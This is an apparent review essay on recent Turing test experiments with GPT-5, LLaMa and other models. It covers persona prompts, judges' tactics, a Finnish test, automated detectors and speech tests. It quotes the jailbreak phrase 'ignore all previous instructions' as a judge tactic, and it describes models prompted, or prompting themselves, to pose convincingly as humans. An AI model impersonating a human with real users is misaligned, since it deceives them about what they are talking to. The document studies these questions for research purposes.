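The 15-minute test had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, and judges could not end a game early. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. It won 89 of its 150 games, or 59%. The standard error is √(0.593 × 0.407 / 150), about 4 percentage points, so the approximate 95% interval is 51% to 67%. This is good evidence that judges couldn't tell the human from GPT-5 in 15 minutes, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 seemed more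 human than real people, because the interval only just excludes 50%.

The extra time may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa offers the best comparison because it used the same persona prompt in both tests. Its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. GPT-5's win rate was also well below GPT-4.5's, but that could reflect the change of model.

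### What judges asked and noticed

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the other party was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, which models' training data covers extensively. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tactics helped or whether better judges were more likely to use them.

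Judges most often explained their verdicts by the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they relied on how directly someone answered questions, or on what that person didn't know. One judge picked as human the party who "didn't know something that any AI should know". This fits the 2009 respondent's view that a machine would have to hide its superior abilities.

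Colloquial Finnish misled judges in a test in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, counted 23 occasions on which judges took it as a sign of a human. The judges were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided the other six. They seem to have assumed that a machine would write formal Finnish, but the model was often more colloquial than the human.

### Does the persona prompt spoil the result?

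The same models did much worse without the persona prompt, so the people who wrote it arguably deserve much of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules a person wrote. Without any prompt, a language model would fail because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

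These replies are convincing about whether the models passed, but less so about what the models can do unaided. Jones and Bergen concede that even very capable models couldn't easily work out on their own what would seem human. The character may also lower the judge's expectations. In the earlier two-party experiment, a similar prompt told the model that it was bad at maths and didn't know much, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares this prompt to Eugene Goostman's guise as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks can't fully explain a model's success, because it has to seem more human than about half the real people it competes with. But if judges decide largely on style, the right style may be enough to win a short game. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

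The Finnish test partly answers the objection. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. It invented a Finnish student or young worker who wrote casually, forgot details and was sometimes unsure. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had expected the model to fail, because it had probably seen far less Finnish than English, but 17 of the 36 final verdicts (47%) were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. So by 2026 a model could write a workable persona for itself when asked.

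### Can a null result prove a pass?

Jones and Bergen's rule counts a failure to find a difference as a pass, and small experiments often miss differences that exist. In reply, Jones and Bergen point to ELIZA's low score and to GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, which scored significantly above 50% in both groups. The second point is strong, because careless guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. It could therefore help a weak machine pass, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, since it won only 49 of 108 games with the students.

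The problem is much clearer in the Finnish result. Leaving out the undecided judges, 17 of 33 were right, and the approximate 95% interval runs from 34% to 69%. The 36 games therefore rule out near-perfect detection, but the judges' true accuracy could still have been two in three, which would mean they usually detected the model.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never beat people at being human, and that a score well above 50% means something was wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen attribute such scores to judges comparing each party with their own idea of a person, which some real people fit badly. That seems right, but it means that a winning machine matches judges' expectations well and may still write differently from a person.

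*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts. The original human judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, on 89%. When the hidden model had the persona prompt, the human judges' accuracy was 40% and Claude's was 59%, while GPTZero did about as well as before. Much of what still distinguishes the models' text from people's may therefore be statistical patterns that a human reader would struggle to see.

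Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that a judge can fail to tell human and machine texts apart either because the texts are equivalent or because the judge misses differences between them. They asked people and models to explain short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, then had over 3,800 people judge the answers. The judges could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones more often than chance, though less well than GPT-4's. GPT-5 was better than the human judges at telling the answers apart. The judges read single written answers rather than conversations, but the result gives another reason to think that people miss signs they might learn to use.

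### Would better-motivated or expert judges do better?

Jones and Bergen used lay judges, as Turing had specified, and paid no bonus for correct verdicts. They again point to ELIZA as evidence that the judges made an effort. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who judged well. But Jones and Bergen agree that bonuses, expert judges and practice with feedback all need testing.

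One experiment, by Rahimov and colleagues, offered a bonus for correct judgments. In five-minute three-party games, the judge and the hidden human each earned $0.50, plus another $0.50 if the judge was right. Judges were right in 27 of 29 games against a model without a persona prompt and in 22 of 31 against the same model with one. They appear to have done much better than Jones and Bergen's judges, but they faced Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the LLaMa that passed has 405 billion. The experiment therefore can't show that a bonus would help against a strong model. The more striking result is perhaps that such a small model fooled the judge in nine of the 31 games it played with a persona prompt.

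Knowing the subject may help judges more than a bonus does. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model could reproduce the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes the more direct approach of finding the people who are best at telling machines from humans and using only them as judges.

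### Longer conversations

*A Rigorous Turing Test* attributes the earlier passes to time limits. In its experiment, students and staff at the University of Canterbury judged GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit and correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The games took about 14 minutes on average. The researchers ran Turing's man–woman game as a baseline, and judges were right in 16 of 37 games. That is close enough to chance to support Jones and Bergen's use of 50% as the standard.

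The time limit probably doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted about as long as the Canterbury ones, and their judges were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5. The Canterbury judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games either. But the models and prompts differed a great deal. The Canterbury experiment used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and prompted it to answer formally, in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen's results suggest this is a poor way to seem human.

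Judges in the Finnish games asked only about five questions each on average, which is less conversation than in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The Finnish games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, a range that includes the hour the AGI-09 survey advised respondents to imagine, but participants were judging and answering at the same time. The judges were lay volunteers from a university's list who had a chance to win a gift card but no reward for accuracy.

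The hardest test that language models have clearly passed lasted fifteen minutes and used lay judges. No one appears to have published results from a test in which expert judges held an ordinary conversation with a model for an hour or more. Jones and Bergen list longer tests and expert judges as future work, and Metaculus's question about a long, informed and adversarial test was still open in October 2025.

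Speech has been harder for AI than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of recorded conversations, of which about 73% were correct. This figure includes conversations between two people and conversations with synthetic voices reading a script. For conversations between a person and a speech system, listeners were correct 84% of the time. They mistook the nine systems for humans between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system.

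The listeners did far better than Jones and Bergen's judges, even though they heard only short recordings and couldn't ask questions. Li and colleagues found that the systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people, but spoke with stiff rhythm and weak emotion and often agreed too eagerly. The systems, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The experiment has little bearing on whether AI has passed Turing's own test, which uses typed text.

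### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen think the Turing test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness. GPT-4o's poor performance is some of the best evidence for this. With the minimal prompt it won 21% of its games, no better than ELIZA, although it could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could only rearrange its user's sentences. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. If the test measured intelligence at all directly, the two systems shouldn't have scored nearly the same.

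Jones and Bergen suggest that the test has changed because machines have changed. In 1950 a machine was most likely to give itself away by a lack of intelligence, and Turing expected judges to ask about chess and arithmetic. Computers are now so good at both that not knowing an answer seems human. Jones and Bergen still allow that passing could be one piece of evidence about intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen also reject the idea that the test measures general intelligence. In their view, passing shows that a machine can seem to belong to a particular social world, and it depends partly on what the judges believe machines can do.

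Others think a harder test would measure intelligence. Rahimov and colleagues want longer games with experienced judges, and tasks such as writing software or interpreting video. Their case is reasonable, because a machine that nobody could detect under those conditions would have to be very capable. But most of the evidence for its ability would come from the tasks, and researchers could set those without asking the machine to pretend to be a person.

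Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test, and that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people consider a machine intelligent. He contrasts credulous judges, who have an ordinary conversation and notice nothing wrong, with incredulous judges, experts who probe for missing abilities. Language models have convinced the first kind but generally not the second. Jones and Bergen's judges fall in between because they knew that one party was a machine, but most just chatted.

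A policy article in *Science* in August 2026 proposes giving up imitation as a goal. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge AI centre where one of the article's seven authors works, the article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debate about AGI, even though researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. It would instead ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with the system makes people more capable, and whether its use is good for society. A system could do well on all three even if people could easily tell it was a machine.
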